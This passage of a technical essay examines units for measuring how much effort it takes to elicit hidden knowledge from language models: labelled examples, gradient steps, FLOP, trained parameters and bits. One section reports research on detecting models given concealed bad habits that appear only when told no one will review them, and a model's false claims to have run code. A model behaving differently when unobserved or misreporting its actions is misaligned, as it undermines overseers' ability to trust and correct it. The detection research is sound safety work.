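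Using the same elicitation method for every model makes their example counts comparable. Raghavendra and colleagues used the same settings for every model in a family on a given task and dataset size, with three passes over the data. Reporting separate counts for prompting and training would make comparisons more precise. But a fixed method may suit one model better than another, and results from the password-locked and circuit-broken models show how much this can change the conclusion about what a model knows. Taking the best result from a fixed list of methods reduces this problem, though a model whose knowledge is hidden from every method on the list would still appear to lack it.

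### The cost of choosing examples

An investigator who searches a million labelled examples for the ten that work best can report a count of ten, which leaves out the other labels the search needed. The search can also pass information to the model. There are about 2¹⁷⁸ ways to choose ten examples from a million, so the choice can carry up to 178 bits. If the investigator chooses the examples by their effect on the test, that is enough in principle to encode the answers to 178 yes-or-no test questions.

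Choosing the settings by their test results also uses labels that the count of examples leaves out. For each number of examples, Greenblatt and colleagues tried three lengths of training and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the test set, which was a fifth of each dataset (2,500 problems for mathematics). A result that "needs one example" may therefore have used thousands of other labels. Still, a choice among three options carries less than two bits, so it can't have taught the model much mathematics.

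Keeping whichever version scores highest can, however, make the gain look bigger than it is. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% and a test has 100 questions, so the standard error is five points. The best of ten independent measurements will then be nearly eight points too high on average. The effect is smaller for successive versions from one training run, because they are not independent, but it may account for part of the 10-point gains in the benign models, since the testers selected versions this way.

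Drawing examples at random prevents an investigator from searching for ideal ones. To cover the remaining choices, the investigator can count every label used to select examples, tune settings or decide when to stop. The count excludes final test labels as long as they influence none of these choices. The four demonstrations for Mistral-24B came from 400 questions that Niyigaba and colleagues reserved for training and tuning, so the count under this rule could be as high as 400.

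Counting the whole pool can also overstate the effort required. Someone who picks ten questions from a million unlabelled ones and answers only those ten has supplied only ten labels. Labels also vary in price and quality, so pools of equal size can take very different amounts of human effort.

It is also unclear whether a grade counts as a label. In another experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues used no demonstrations. In each of 50 rounds, the model wrote 640 answers and trained on the best 64, as judged by whether they were correct. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and error explanation, provided the weak answers it started from were good enough. If grades count as labels, the experiment used 32,000 labels rather than none.

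## Gradient steps and compute as the unit

A count of labelled examples leaves out how much work the computer does with them. Three units measure that work:

- **Gradient steps:** the smallest number of weight updates after which the model reaches the performance bar on held-out questions.
- **Training FLOP:** the smallest amount of arithmetic with which a permitted training run reaches the bar.
- **FLOP per answer:** the arithmetic each answer takes once training is over. It grows when the model writes out its reasoning or makes many attempts.

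Steps and training FLOP are both one-off costs.

### Why step counts are unreliable

The number of steps depends on the batch size. One pass over 1,000 examples takes 100 steps in batches of 10 and 10 steps in batches of 100. A budget of 50 steps would allow only the run with large batches, although both runs process the same text.

It also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on strings from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on strings that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules in their output. Their internal activity still represented those rules correctly until orders of magnitude more steps had passed. With a learning rate η, the number of steps scaled as

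steps until the output changes ∝ 1/η

steps until the internal representation changes ∝ 1/η².

Suppose, for illustration, that the output changes after 100 steps and the representation after 100,000. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the output would change after 1,000 steps and the representation after 10 million. The first count grows tenfold and the second a hundredfold, so no single conversion factor can correct both. These experiments measured how models lose behavior, and the number of steps needed to regain it may scale differently, but a step budget is still hard to interpret without a stated learning rate.

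### Converting a training run into FLOP

Training compute doesn't depend on how an investigator divides the text into batches. If the hypothetical example model trains once on 1,000 examples of 200 tokens, it processes 200,000 tokens, which takes

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁵) = 8.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

That is one ten-millionth of its pretraining compute. The learning rate still matters, because it affects how many passes the model needs.

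A FLOP count also includes repeated passes over the same example, which a count of examples leaves out. Greenblatt and colleagues trained on single demonstrations for up to 1,024 passes. On the example model, making 1,000 passes over one 200-token example takes 8.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, the same as making one pass over 1,000 such examples.

Counting gradient steps also leaves out the compute used to generate training text. In the experiment where Greenblatt and colleagues used grades instead of demonstrations, the model wrote 32,000 answers and was trained on 3,200 of them. If the example model did this with 200-token answers, writing them would take about 9.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and training on the selected ones 2.7 × 10¹⁶. More than three quarters of the compute would go into writing the answers, which involves no gradient steps.

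### Abilities that return after a few steps

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues provided early evidence that fine-tuning often hides abilities without removing them. They trained small models to count a letter in artificial strings, fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps to count a different letter, and then retrained them on the original letter.

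The original ability returned in 100 to 1,000 steps when pretraining had included plenty of practice with both letters, and in about 3,000 when it had included little practice with the new letter. A comparison model that could initially count only the other letter needed 4,500 steps, and reached perfect accuracy only with the larger of two learning rates. Learning the ability therefore sometimes took less than twice as many steps as recovering it.

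They repeated the test with models that write short children's stories. They trained the models to stop including plot twists, then to include them again. The table gives the share of stories with a twist for two of these models and for one whose pretraining had contained no twists. All three started at 12%.

| Model | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, larger learning rate | 56% | 69% | 75% |
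| Twists suppressed, smaller learning rate | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 31% | 44% | 81% |

With a bar of 60%, a budget of 300 steps separates the models that had the ability from the one that lacked it. By 3,000 steps, that model has also learned to write twists, so the larger budget doesn't separate them. The percentages are also noisy. Another suppressed model fell from 88% at 30 steps to 50% at 300.

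*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports an even faster loss, with accuracy on an old task falling from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. The researchers could still recover nearly all of that accuracy, and even at the end of the new training they recovered 96%.

A model can even recover old facts without retraining on them. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and later declined slowly.

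They explain the collapse by a shift that all the facts share. Early in fine-tuning, the updates push the model's internal states in a common direction, toward the new answers. This hides the old facts but leaves the differences between them mostly intact. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift interferes with predicting them, and further training reverses it. The collapse ended when the model had learned the new facts, rather than after a particular number of steps. Subtracting the shift from the internal states also removed the collapse, so an investigator who is allowed to edit those states might need no gradient steps.

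### Equal scores and unequal responses to training

A model's present score doesn't determine how much training it needs to reach the bar. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, give a short proof of the general point. Suppose two models have equal scores, but the same small training run would raise one score by r and the other by r′. A forecast f that uses only their scores has to be the same for both, so

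max(|f − r|, |f − r′|) ≥ ½ |r − r′|.

If one model would gain 2 points and the other 12, the best shared forecast is 7, which is wrong by 5 points for each.

To see how much this matters in practice, they took 135 versions of models from five families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained each version for eight steps on 32 examples of mathematics, code, science or reading, and measured how its performance changed. They then compared forecasts of this change based on current performance with forecasts based on how each version had responded to four short training runs on unrelated artificial tasks. Using these responses cut the mean squared error by 39.4% in the first three families. In a fourth family, held out for testing, the reduction was 71.8% or 78.3%, depending on the forecasting method.

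The experiment gives indirect evidence about elicitation cost, because it tested how well researchers can predict a response and did not compare pairs of models with identical scores. Results after eight steps may also be a poor guide to how much training a model needs to reach a high threshold. Still, the experiment makes it risky to infer from equal benchmark scores that two models are equally close to knowing something.

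### Reasoning before an answer

The example model uses 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP for a direct answer of 100 tokens, 1.4 × 10¹⁴ for an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and 1.4 × 10¹⁵ for 1,000 separate direct answers. Answering six questions with 1,000 samples each therefore takes as much compute as the fine-tuning run on 1,000 examples.

Reasoning helps with calculations because each line can build on earlier ones. It also helps with recalling facts that need no derivation. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning on simple factual questions produced correct answers that were otherwise "effectively unreachable". It identifies two causes. Generating more tokens gives the model more computation, whatever their content, and mentioning related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve.

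*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* estimates that frontier models can recall 10–20% of facts only by reasoning first. Some of the correct answers gained by reasoning probably come from inference or luck, but the results suggest that most come from recall. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the researchers classed as encoded but not directly known, compared with 5–20% of those they classed as not encoded.

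Reasoning helped more with facts that are harder to recall. It improved Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, so the verdict on case 3 depends partly on whether the budget per answer allows reasoning.

Even a model that reasons by default may not reason in the best way. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt improved GPT-OSS-20B's recall by 1.1% and 1.3% on two sets of factual questions, but didn't help on mathematics. The gains are small, but they show that one standard reasoning run gives only an upper limit on the compute needed for recall.

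### Answers a model can recognize but not produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one. The degree of knowledge, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs.

K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use the probabilities the model assigns to its output, including the probability that it labels a proposed answer correct. Internal scores can use any of the model's internal activity. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external one.

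One of their examples is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with a similar name, and Gemma 2 9B gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 76%. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking by output probability got three pairs right. Asking the model to judge each answer got five right, and using a simple classifier on the model's internal activity got all eight.

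They tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, drawing 1,000 answers per question. K was on average 40% higher with the internal score than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%.

Training the classifier could have taught it some of the answers. To prevent this, the researchers made sure the training and test questions shared no people, companies or other entities. Classifiers that saw only the text of the questions and answers did no better than chance on the test.

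On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the candidates, and on 9% of all questions the classifier ranked it above every wrong candidate. Under stricter conditions, which also required the correct answer's output probability to be below 1%, the figure was 7.2%.

If knowledge is defined by how much compute it takes to elicit, whether the model knows these answers depends on whether the investigator starts with a short list of candidates. Checking a short list takes little compute, but without one the investigator has to search. Gekhman and colleagues note that a question about someone's spouse has about 8.2 billion possible answers. Scoring all of them for one question with the example model, at 100 tokens each, would take about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly a seventh of the model's pretraining compute. Also, even if the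 classifier ranks the right person above up to 1,000 sampled names, it might not rank that person above everyone else.

Failing 1,000 times doesn't prove that a model would never produce the answer. If the chance of a correct answer is p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of producing the answer (p = 0.001), there is about a 37% chance that 1,000 attempts all fail. Making 10,000 attempts would almost certainly produce the answer but take ten times the compute.

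### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers use the same measure, success within k samples, to study what reinforcement learning does to a model. A problem counts as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. Their disputes are usually about the version of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers to problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

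*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier study in which this training often raised a model's success rate on a single attempt without expanding the set of problems it could solve given many attempts. Sometimes that set shrank.

Suppose a model is tested many times on 100 questions. It answers 50 of them correctly in half its attempts, 40 in one attempt out of a hundred, and 10 never. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 95% on the first 50 questions and to 50% on 20 of the next 40. It no longer answers the other 20 correctly at all.

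| Attempts per question | Expected number solved before training | Expected number solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 58 |
| 16 | 56 | 70 |
| 128 | 79 | 70 |
| 1,024 | 90 | 70 |

Training more than doubles what the model knows if we allow one attempt per answer, but reduces what it knows if we allow 128. Researchers who allow different numbers of attempts can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same training run.

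One side of the dispute holds that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites recent evidence that reinforcement learning may activate or rearrange abilities more than it adds knowledge. A plausible reason is that training has nothing to reinforce on a problem with no successful attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* accepts this as a limit of the standard method but argues that additional structure from outside can overcome it. It tests whether the trained model can solve problems that the original model failed, given the same large number of samples.

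Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the name of a training method doesn't determine whether it elicits capabilities or creates them. They define a model's "accessible support" as the behaviors it can practically produce with finite budgets for sampling, search and training. They call training elicitation if it makes these behaviors more likely, and creation if it makes new behaviors accessible. The definition needs finite budgets because a language model gives almost every possible text some probability above zero, so without them almost any behavior would count as accessible.

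They describe reinforcement learning with a formula borrowed from the physics of free energy. If p₀ is the original probability of an answer y to a prompt x, and R is its reward, the ideal result of training is

q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) × exp(R(x, y)/β),

where β controls how close the trained model stays to the original. Suppose a correct answer starts with a probability of 0.1%, a common wrong one with 50%, and only the correct answer earns a reward of 1. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The correct answer then becomes about 44 times as likely as the wrong one. A dramatic improvement can therefore come from an answer that the model already gave once in a thousand attempts.

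Li and Liu divide behaviors into four groups:

- **Basins** contain behaviors that the model already produces reliably.
- **Tails** contain rare behaviors that appear with enough samples.
- **Barriers** separate the model from behaviors that require a series of unlikely intermediate steps.
- **Unsupported** behaviors have no probability under the original model.

Training on behaviors in basins and tails is elicitation. Getting past a barrier usually takes something more, such as a search that keeps promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools. They agree that reinforcement learning can help create abilities this way, but credit its combination with these additions rather than the reward alone.

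The paper is a conceptual argument without experiments, and it sets no numerical budget. It therefore leaves open whether an answer that appears once in 10,000 samples counts as in the tail of the model's output distribution or out of reach. A definition by elicitation cost also allows reinforcement learning as an elicitation procedure. An investigator can train the model once instead of drawing thousands of samples for every question, so whether the model counts as knowing an answer depends on the one-off training budget as well as the budget per answer.

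### Information from choosing among samples

Success within k samples assumes that a person or a program can pick out the correct attempt. That selection can add information the model doesn't have.

Suppose the model writes k answers in a numbered list, and an outside judge picks one. Anyone with the list needs only the number of the chosen answer to reproduce the result. A number from 1 to k takes log₂ k bits to specify, so the choice can supply at most

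log₂ k bits.

For k = 1,024, this is 10 bits, about as much as it takes to pick one name out of 1,000.

When a question has a short answer, with few possibilities and some chance that the model produces each one, the answer will count as known once k is large enough. If a model guesses evenly among 1,000 names for the founder of the invented company in case 5, its samples include the right name about 64% of the time when k is 1,024, and more than 99% of the time when k is 5,000. For a yes-or-no question, ten random guesses include the right answer 99.9% of the time.

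Choosing one of 1,024 attempts supplies at most ten bits of information. That is too little to specify a long answer such as a page of correct proof, so if one of the attempts is a valid proof, nearly all of its content came from the model. But if the judge checks only a three-digit final answer, the model can still succeed by guessing.

A judge who checks intermediate steps can supply more information. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds about once in a million times. If a judge confirms each step before the model continues, the solution takes about 40 attempted steps on average, but the judge's choices supply about 20 bits. Getting past one of Li and Liu's barriers may take little compute because much of the guidance comes from outside the model.

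One way to avoid outside information is to have the model choose among its own answers. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, the models' usual single answers were correct 21.2% of the time on average. Taking the most common answer in 1,000 samples raised this to 22.0%, and choosing with the internal classifier raised it to 23.7%. A perfect outside judge would have reached 44.3%. The researchers note that many of the additional correct answers could be guesses.

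Picking a correct answer from a large sample is also difficult. If comparisons between answers are independent, a scorer that ranks 99.9% of pairs correctly will place one correct answer above 999 wrong ones only about 37% of the time.

An investigator who uses an outside judge can compare the model with blind guessing. If the model gives the correct answer with probability p, it takes about 1/p samples to find that answer and about log₂(1/p) bits of information to pick it out. Blind guessing among 1,000 names requires about 10 bits. A model that names the right founder once in ten attempts requires only about 3.3, so the model has supplied the other 6.7. A budget in FLOP alone misses this difference because it includes the compute used to produce the samples but not the information used to choose among them.

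## Added parameters and bits as the unit

Parameters and bits measure how much an investigator adds to a model to get answers out of it. A small addition can hold few new facts, so if the model answers well afterwards, it probably already contained most of what it needed.

### Counting trained parameters

With trained parameters as the unit, elicitation cost is the smallest number of parameters that training has to adjust before the model reaches the performance bar. The investigator can train a few of the model's own parameters, or freeze them all and train an adapter, which is a small set of new parameters added to the model. LoRA, the common kind, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. If the large matrix has d₁ rows and d₂ columns, an adapter of rank r has

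r × (d₁ + d₂) parameters.

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of the gap. If the pretrained model scored 30% and the fully fine-tuned one 70%, recovering half the gap would give a score of 50%, and recovering 95% would give 68%. The pattern held across model families, sizes and types of task.

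A logistic curve fits the results, so the recovered share of the gap rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Suppose, for illustration, that the curve is logistic in the log of the parameter count and passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000. Recovering 80% of the gap would take about 900 parameters, and recovering 99% would take about 130,000.

Choosing the parameters at random matters because a search for the best 100 in the example model could itself pass up to 2,700 bits of information to the model. A search for ideal labelled examples could pass information in the same way.

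*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao et al., 2026) detects behavior that a model normally hides by limiting how many parameters are trained. The researchers gave versions of Qwen3-8B a bad habit, such as leaving out obvious risks, which appeared only when the prompt said that nobody would review the response. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from controls without the habit. They then trained a random fraction of each model's parameters for 100 steps on 450 blatant examples of the habit. For most habits, the two kinds of model differed most when the fraction was 3–10%. With too few parameters neither learned the habit, and with too many both did. These results can be attributed to the parameter limit because the numbers of steps and examples stayed the same.

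The method also worked on a behavior that nobody had planted, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's occasional false claims to have run code. Training 5% of an adapter's parameters produced 64% as much of this behavior as training all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that an earlier search had failed to find in the model.

These experiments measure what a model is inclined to do, which can differ from what it knows. Gemma 3 27B needed at least a quarter of the adapter's parameters to learn to answer English questions in Greek, a language it can presumably write already. Needing many adapter parameters may therefore reflect a strong habit, in this case replying in the language of the question.

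Parameters also vary in precision. A 32-bit parameter can take 2³² values and a 4-bit parameter only 16, so 100 parameters can hold at most 3,200 bits at 32-bit precision and 400 bits at 4-bit precision. A run that trains few parameters may still need many examples and steps. Training 100 parameters on a million labeled examples counts as 100 in this unit, even though the model has to process every example in full.

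### How much a parameter can store

A parameter budget can separate elicitation from teaching only if it allows too few parameters to store the answers. Allen-Zhu and Li measured storage in a 2024 follow-up to their biography experiments, using up to 20 million invented people. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits after training did not reduce storage, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

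Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings. These strings contain no pattern to learn, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorizing them. They estimated that models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so precision affects capacity less than the difference in bit width would imply, at least above 8 bits.

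The bits-per-parameter figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.8 bits per parameter for models trained on random labels. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) estimates the smallest width at which a model can memorize a dataset perfectly, rather than giving a single rate.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) found that adapters on a small model memorized 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, again with random strings. On two versions of Qwen2.5, the range was 2.0 to 2.5. The amounts were still rising when training stopped, so they are lower bounds.

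At 2 bits each, an adapter with 10 million parameters can store 20 million bits, or

20,000,000 / 50 = 400,000 new facts of 50 bits.

Fifty bits is more than a typical fact needs. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, a birth date takes about 16 bits and an employer 8, and all the details about one person take about 47, not counting the name. A budget of 10 million parameters is therefore enough to teach a model hundreds of thousands of biographies. Testing on held-out questions would reveal that the biographies had been taught, but it would not reveal this about general rules stored in the same parameters.

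By the same calculation, 100 parameters store about 200 bits, or four such facts. If training those parameters closes half the gap on a broad task, the model must already have held most of what the task requires, unless a very short rule can solve the task.

The same number of parameters doesn't always store the same amount of information. Tan and colleagues found that adapters on a model's feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, stored 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size on its attention layers. On Qwen2.5-0.5B they stored more than four times as much. Prompt tuning, which trains a set of vectors placed before the text, stored only 0.19 bits per parameter.

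Capacity is also only an upper limit on how much information training stores. Tan and colleagues hid random two-digit codes in the training data of an adapter with 2.2 million parameters. With the same number of parameters, ordinary fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the codes, while reinforcement learning stored none because the model rarely guessed a code.

### Measuring an addition by its length

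Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the bits directly. They treat whatever an investigator adds to a model as a computer program and measure the program's length. A task T consists of the possible questions, how often each one comes up, and a rule for scoring the answers. If θ stands for the model's weights, the conditional task complexity is

C(T_δ | θ) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it may use θ.

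A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to the task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, where C(T_δ | θ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the task given the model. This is the general form of the definition by elicitation cost, with bits as the unit and any program allowed. Without the model, the shortest program would often be much longer, and the difference in length is defined as the information that the model contains about the task.

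Elicitation methods that seem to have little in common all become programs:

- **Prompts:** the program stores a compressed prompt, puts it before each question and runs the model.
- **Training data:** the program stores compressed examples, unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers.
- **Adapters:** the program stores the adapter's weights and attaches them to the model.

The model itself compresses the text. If it gives the next token a probability p, storing that token takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so text that the model predicts well adds few bits. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10.

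Suppose the example model needs 2 bits to encode each token of ordinary text, a made-up figure. A 200-token prompt then takes 400 bits, and 1,000 training examples of 100 tokens each take 200,000 bits. An adapter with 10 million 16-bit parameters takes 160 million bits. The surrounding code adds a little to each total. If all three methods reach the performance bar, the cost of elicitation is about 400 bits, because the prompt takes the fewest.

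The comparison also shows how far a parameter count can overstate what training adds. Other researchers had compressed the change from fine-tuning to about one bit per parameter, and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little information. At that rate, the change to SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, would take 3 billion bits. But anyone with the original model can recreate the change from the training set, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues' largest training set takes up only about 30 million bits.

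The experiments covered grade-school mathematics, translation into French and instruction following. The pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems without an added program. The table gives some of the shortest programs found for larger gains.

| Pretrained model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | Mathematics | 4,358 bits | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | Mathematics | about 1.2 million bits | 78.4% |
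| Olmo3-7B | Mathematics | about 5 million bits | 67.6%, its maximum |
| Olmo3-7B | Instruction following | about 25 million bits | 68.5%, its maximum |
| SmolLM3 3B | Mathematics | about 50 billion bits | 58.4%, its maximum |

A program of 4,358 bits is about 545 bytes, the size of a short paragraph of plain text. That is far too small to teach arithmetic, English and problem solving from scratch. But 50 billion bits is about the size of SmolLM3 at 16 bits per parameter. An investigator with that many bits could replace the model with a different one, so reaching the maximum this way is not evidence that SmolLM3 knew the answers.

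The shortest programs were usually prompts, those of medium length contained training data, and the longest contained adapters. A study that tried only adapters would have missed the shortest programs that elicit the answers.

Post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, greatly reduced the number of bits needed to do well on these tasks. For the finished versions of Olmo3-7B and SmolLM3, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making knowledge the models already had easier to elicit. They caution that the post-training data included the training sets for both the mathematics and the instruction-following tasks, so some of the reduction may come from new learning. In either case, the finished model counts as knowing the answers under a budget of 10,000 bits, because the definition does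 not depend on when the model learned them.

### Bits absorbed from the labels

A program that contains training data has to store the questions as well as the answers. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) count only the bits of generalizable information that a model learns from the answers, which are its training labels. They call this measure excess description length (EDL).

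They explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Alice also has the answers and sends them to Bob one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions. An answer to which the model gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. After each answer, both of them train their copies on it in the same way, so later answers usually take fewer bits. If ℓᵢ is the cost of answer i just before the model trains on it, the total cost of n answers is

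MDL = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ.

MDL stands for minimum description length. Part of this cost would remain however many answers Alice had sent, because even the trained model is uncertain about new questions. If L is the average cost of a new answer after training ends,

EDL = MDL − n × L.

Suppose the training set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The model starts by guessing, which costs 1 bit per label, and ends with a loss of 0.1 bit on new questions. If the loss falls to 0.1 right after the fifth example,

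MDL = 5 × 1 + 995 × 0.1 = 104.5 bits

EDL = 104.5 − 1,000 × 0.1 = 4.5 bits.

If the loss instead falls evenly from 1 bit to 0.1 over the whole run, the average label costs about 0.55 bits, and

EDL ≈ 550 − 100 = 450 bits.

Both runs use the same number of labels and end at the same loss, but one model has to learn a hundred times as much information as the other, and a threshold of 50 bits would separate them.

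A low EDL isn't enough to show that a model knows something, because a model that learns nothing useful also has a low EDL. Each random binary label takes 1 bit to encode during training, and new ones still take 1 bit afterwards, so EDL is zero even if the model memorizes every training label. The same should happen with arbitrary yes-or-no facts about the invented company in case 5. The model fails on the held-out facts, and only the performance bar keeps them from counting as known.

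When the model already has the ability, EDL per example falls from the start as the training set grows, because each additional example adds less. When training teaches the model an ability it lacks, EDL per example can rise before it falls. In a simplified model by Donoway and colleagues, a task involves K separate concepts, and the learner has to see an example of each. EDL per example peaks when the number of examples is about 1.8 times K.

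Learning the answer format can distort this curve. A model new to a task may quickly learn to begin with "The answer is", which lowers the loss before its answers improve. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

### How one example can be enough

Donoway and colleagues use another simplified model, "hypothesis collapse", to explain why a single example can have such a large effect. The learner starts with m equally likely rules for a task, then sees an example that fits only one of them. Its uncertainty about the rule falls from log₂ m bits to zero, and it can then answer every question. With 1,024 rules, one example removes 10 bits of uncertainty.

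By one calculation, an example adds at most log₂ k bits to EDL, where k is the number of possible labels. For a yes-or-no question the maximum is 1 bit, so absorbing very little information seems to produce a much larger gain in knowledge.

This limit holds on average, but not for every example. If only one of the 1,024 rules predicts "yes", the learner gives "yes" a probability of 1 in 1,024, and seeing it provides 10 bits. A "no" is far more likely, but it rules out only one rule. Averaged over both outcomes, a yes-or-no label can't provide more than 1 bit about which rule is correct. Finding one rule among 1,024 takes ten labels even when each question splits the remaining rules in half.

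One example can reliably identify the right rule if its label has many possible values. If each of the 1,024 rules would produce a different worked solution, one solution identifies the rule and provides 10 bits. One example can also be enough if the learner is choosing between only two rules, as the password-locked models may have been.

EDL measures the information the labels had to supply, which is the quantity needed to define what a model knows by elicitation cost. It doesn't limit how much more useful the model becomes. Choosing between two rules takes 1 bit, for example, but the resulting improvement applies to every later question.

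### Evidence that teaching takes more bits

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to several families of language models, on tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. It finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large fraction of a model's maximum performance.

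That finding would be circular if researchers recognized elicitation only by its low EDL, so it helps to control what the model has learned beforehand. Donoway and colleagues summarize an experiment in which they first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols. Training on a related task, which had previously looked like teaching, then looked like elicitation, and the information thresholds they measured fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. When they shuffled the labels, EDL fell almost to zero, as the theory predicts.

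They also found that adapters start to do worse than full fine-tuning once EDL passes a threshold of about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit per parameter for teaching. For an adapter with 10 million parameters, that is 100,000 to 1 million bits for elicitation and more than 10 million for teaching.

The threshold for teaching is not far below the 2 to 3.4 bits that Tan and colleagues measured, so adapters may be running out of storage space. The threshold for elicitation is much lower, and a lack of storage can't explain why. Donoway and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. An investigator who uses these thresholds to classify a new model is therefore relying on a pattern in the models tested so far.

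### Where bit counts go wrong

Nobody can calculate conditional task complexity exactly, so a working program gives only an upper limit on it. The 4,358-bit program shows that 5,000 bits are enough for Olmo3-32B to reach a 70% bar, but not whether 500 bits would be enough.

Program length also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes the complexity of every task by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. That difference is negligible for a program of 50 billion bits, but it could easily be longer than a program of 4,358 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use Python and don't count the code in its libraries. A rule like theirs also has to exclude libraries that contain answers, or a one-line program could look them up.

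EDL depends on the training algorithm, including its learning rate and batch size. In the earlier example, the loss fell after five labels and EDL was 4.5 bits. If a lower learning rate stretched the same drop over 50 labels, EDL would be 45 bits. With batches of 100, the model has to predict 100 labels before its first update, so EDL is at least 90 bits however quickly the model could have learned. Donoway and colleagues see this dependence as informative, since some algorithms extract information more efficiently, but they advise keeping the algorithm fixed when comparing models.

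Both measures leave out most of the work of elicitation. EDL counts the bits for each label only the first time the model is trained on it, so a thousand further passes over the same example add nothing. It also counts no bits for the questions, although choosing them carefully can help the model.

Program length is harder to cheat in this respect. If an investigator searches for the ideal prompt or tries 1,024 random seeds and keeps the best, the program has to contain that prompt or the 10 bits that identify the seed. The length therefore includes the information the search produced but not the effort of searching. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say explicitly that they measure only the finished program, which they found by training on existing datasets and trying many settings.

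Leaving out running time causes the most trouble in case 4, factoring a 100-digit number. A Python program that tries every possible divisor needs about 40 characters, or some 340 bits, and always finds the factors given enough time. With a budget of 1,000 bits and no time limit, every model would therefore count as knowing the factors, even one with random weights, because the program doesn't need the model.

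### Adding a charge for running time

A measure introduced by the computer scientist Leonid Levin adds the logarithm of running time to program length. Applied to conditional task complexity, the cost becomes the smallest value of

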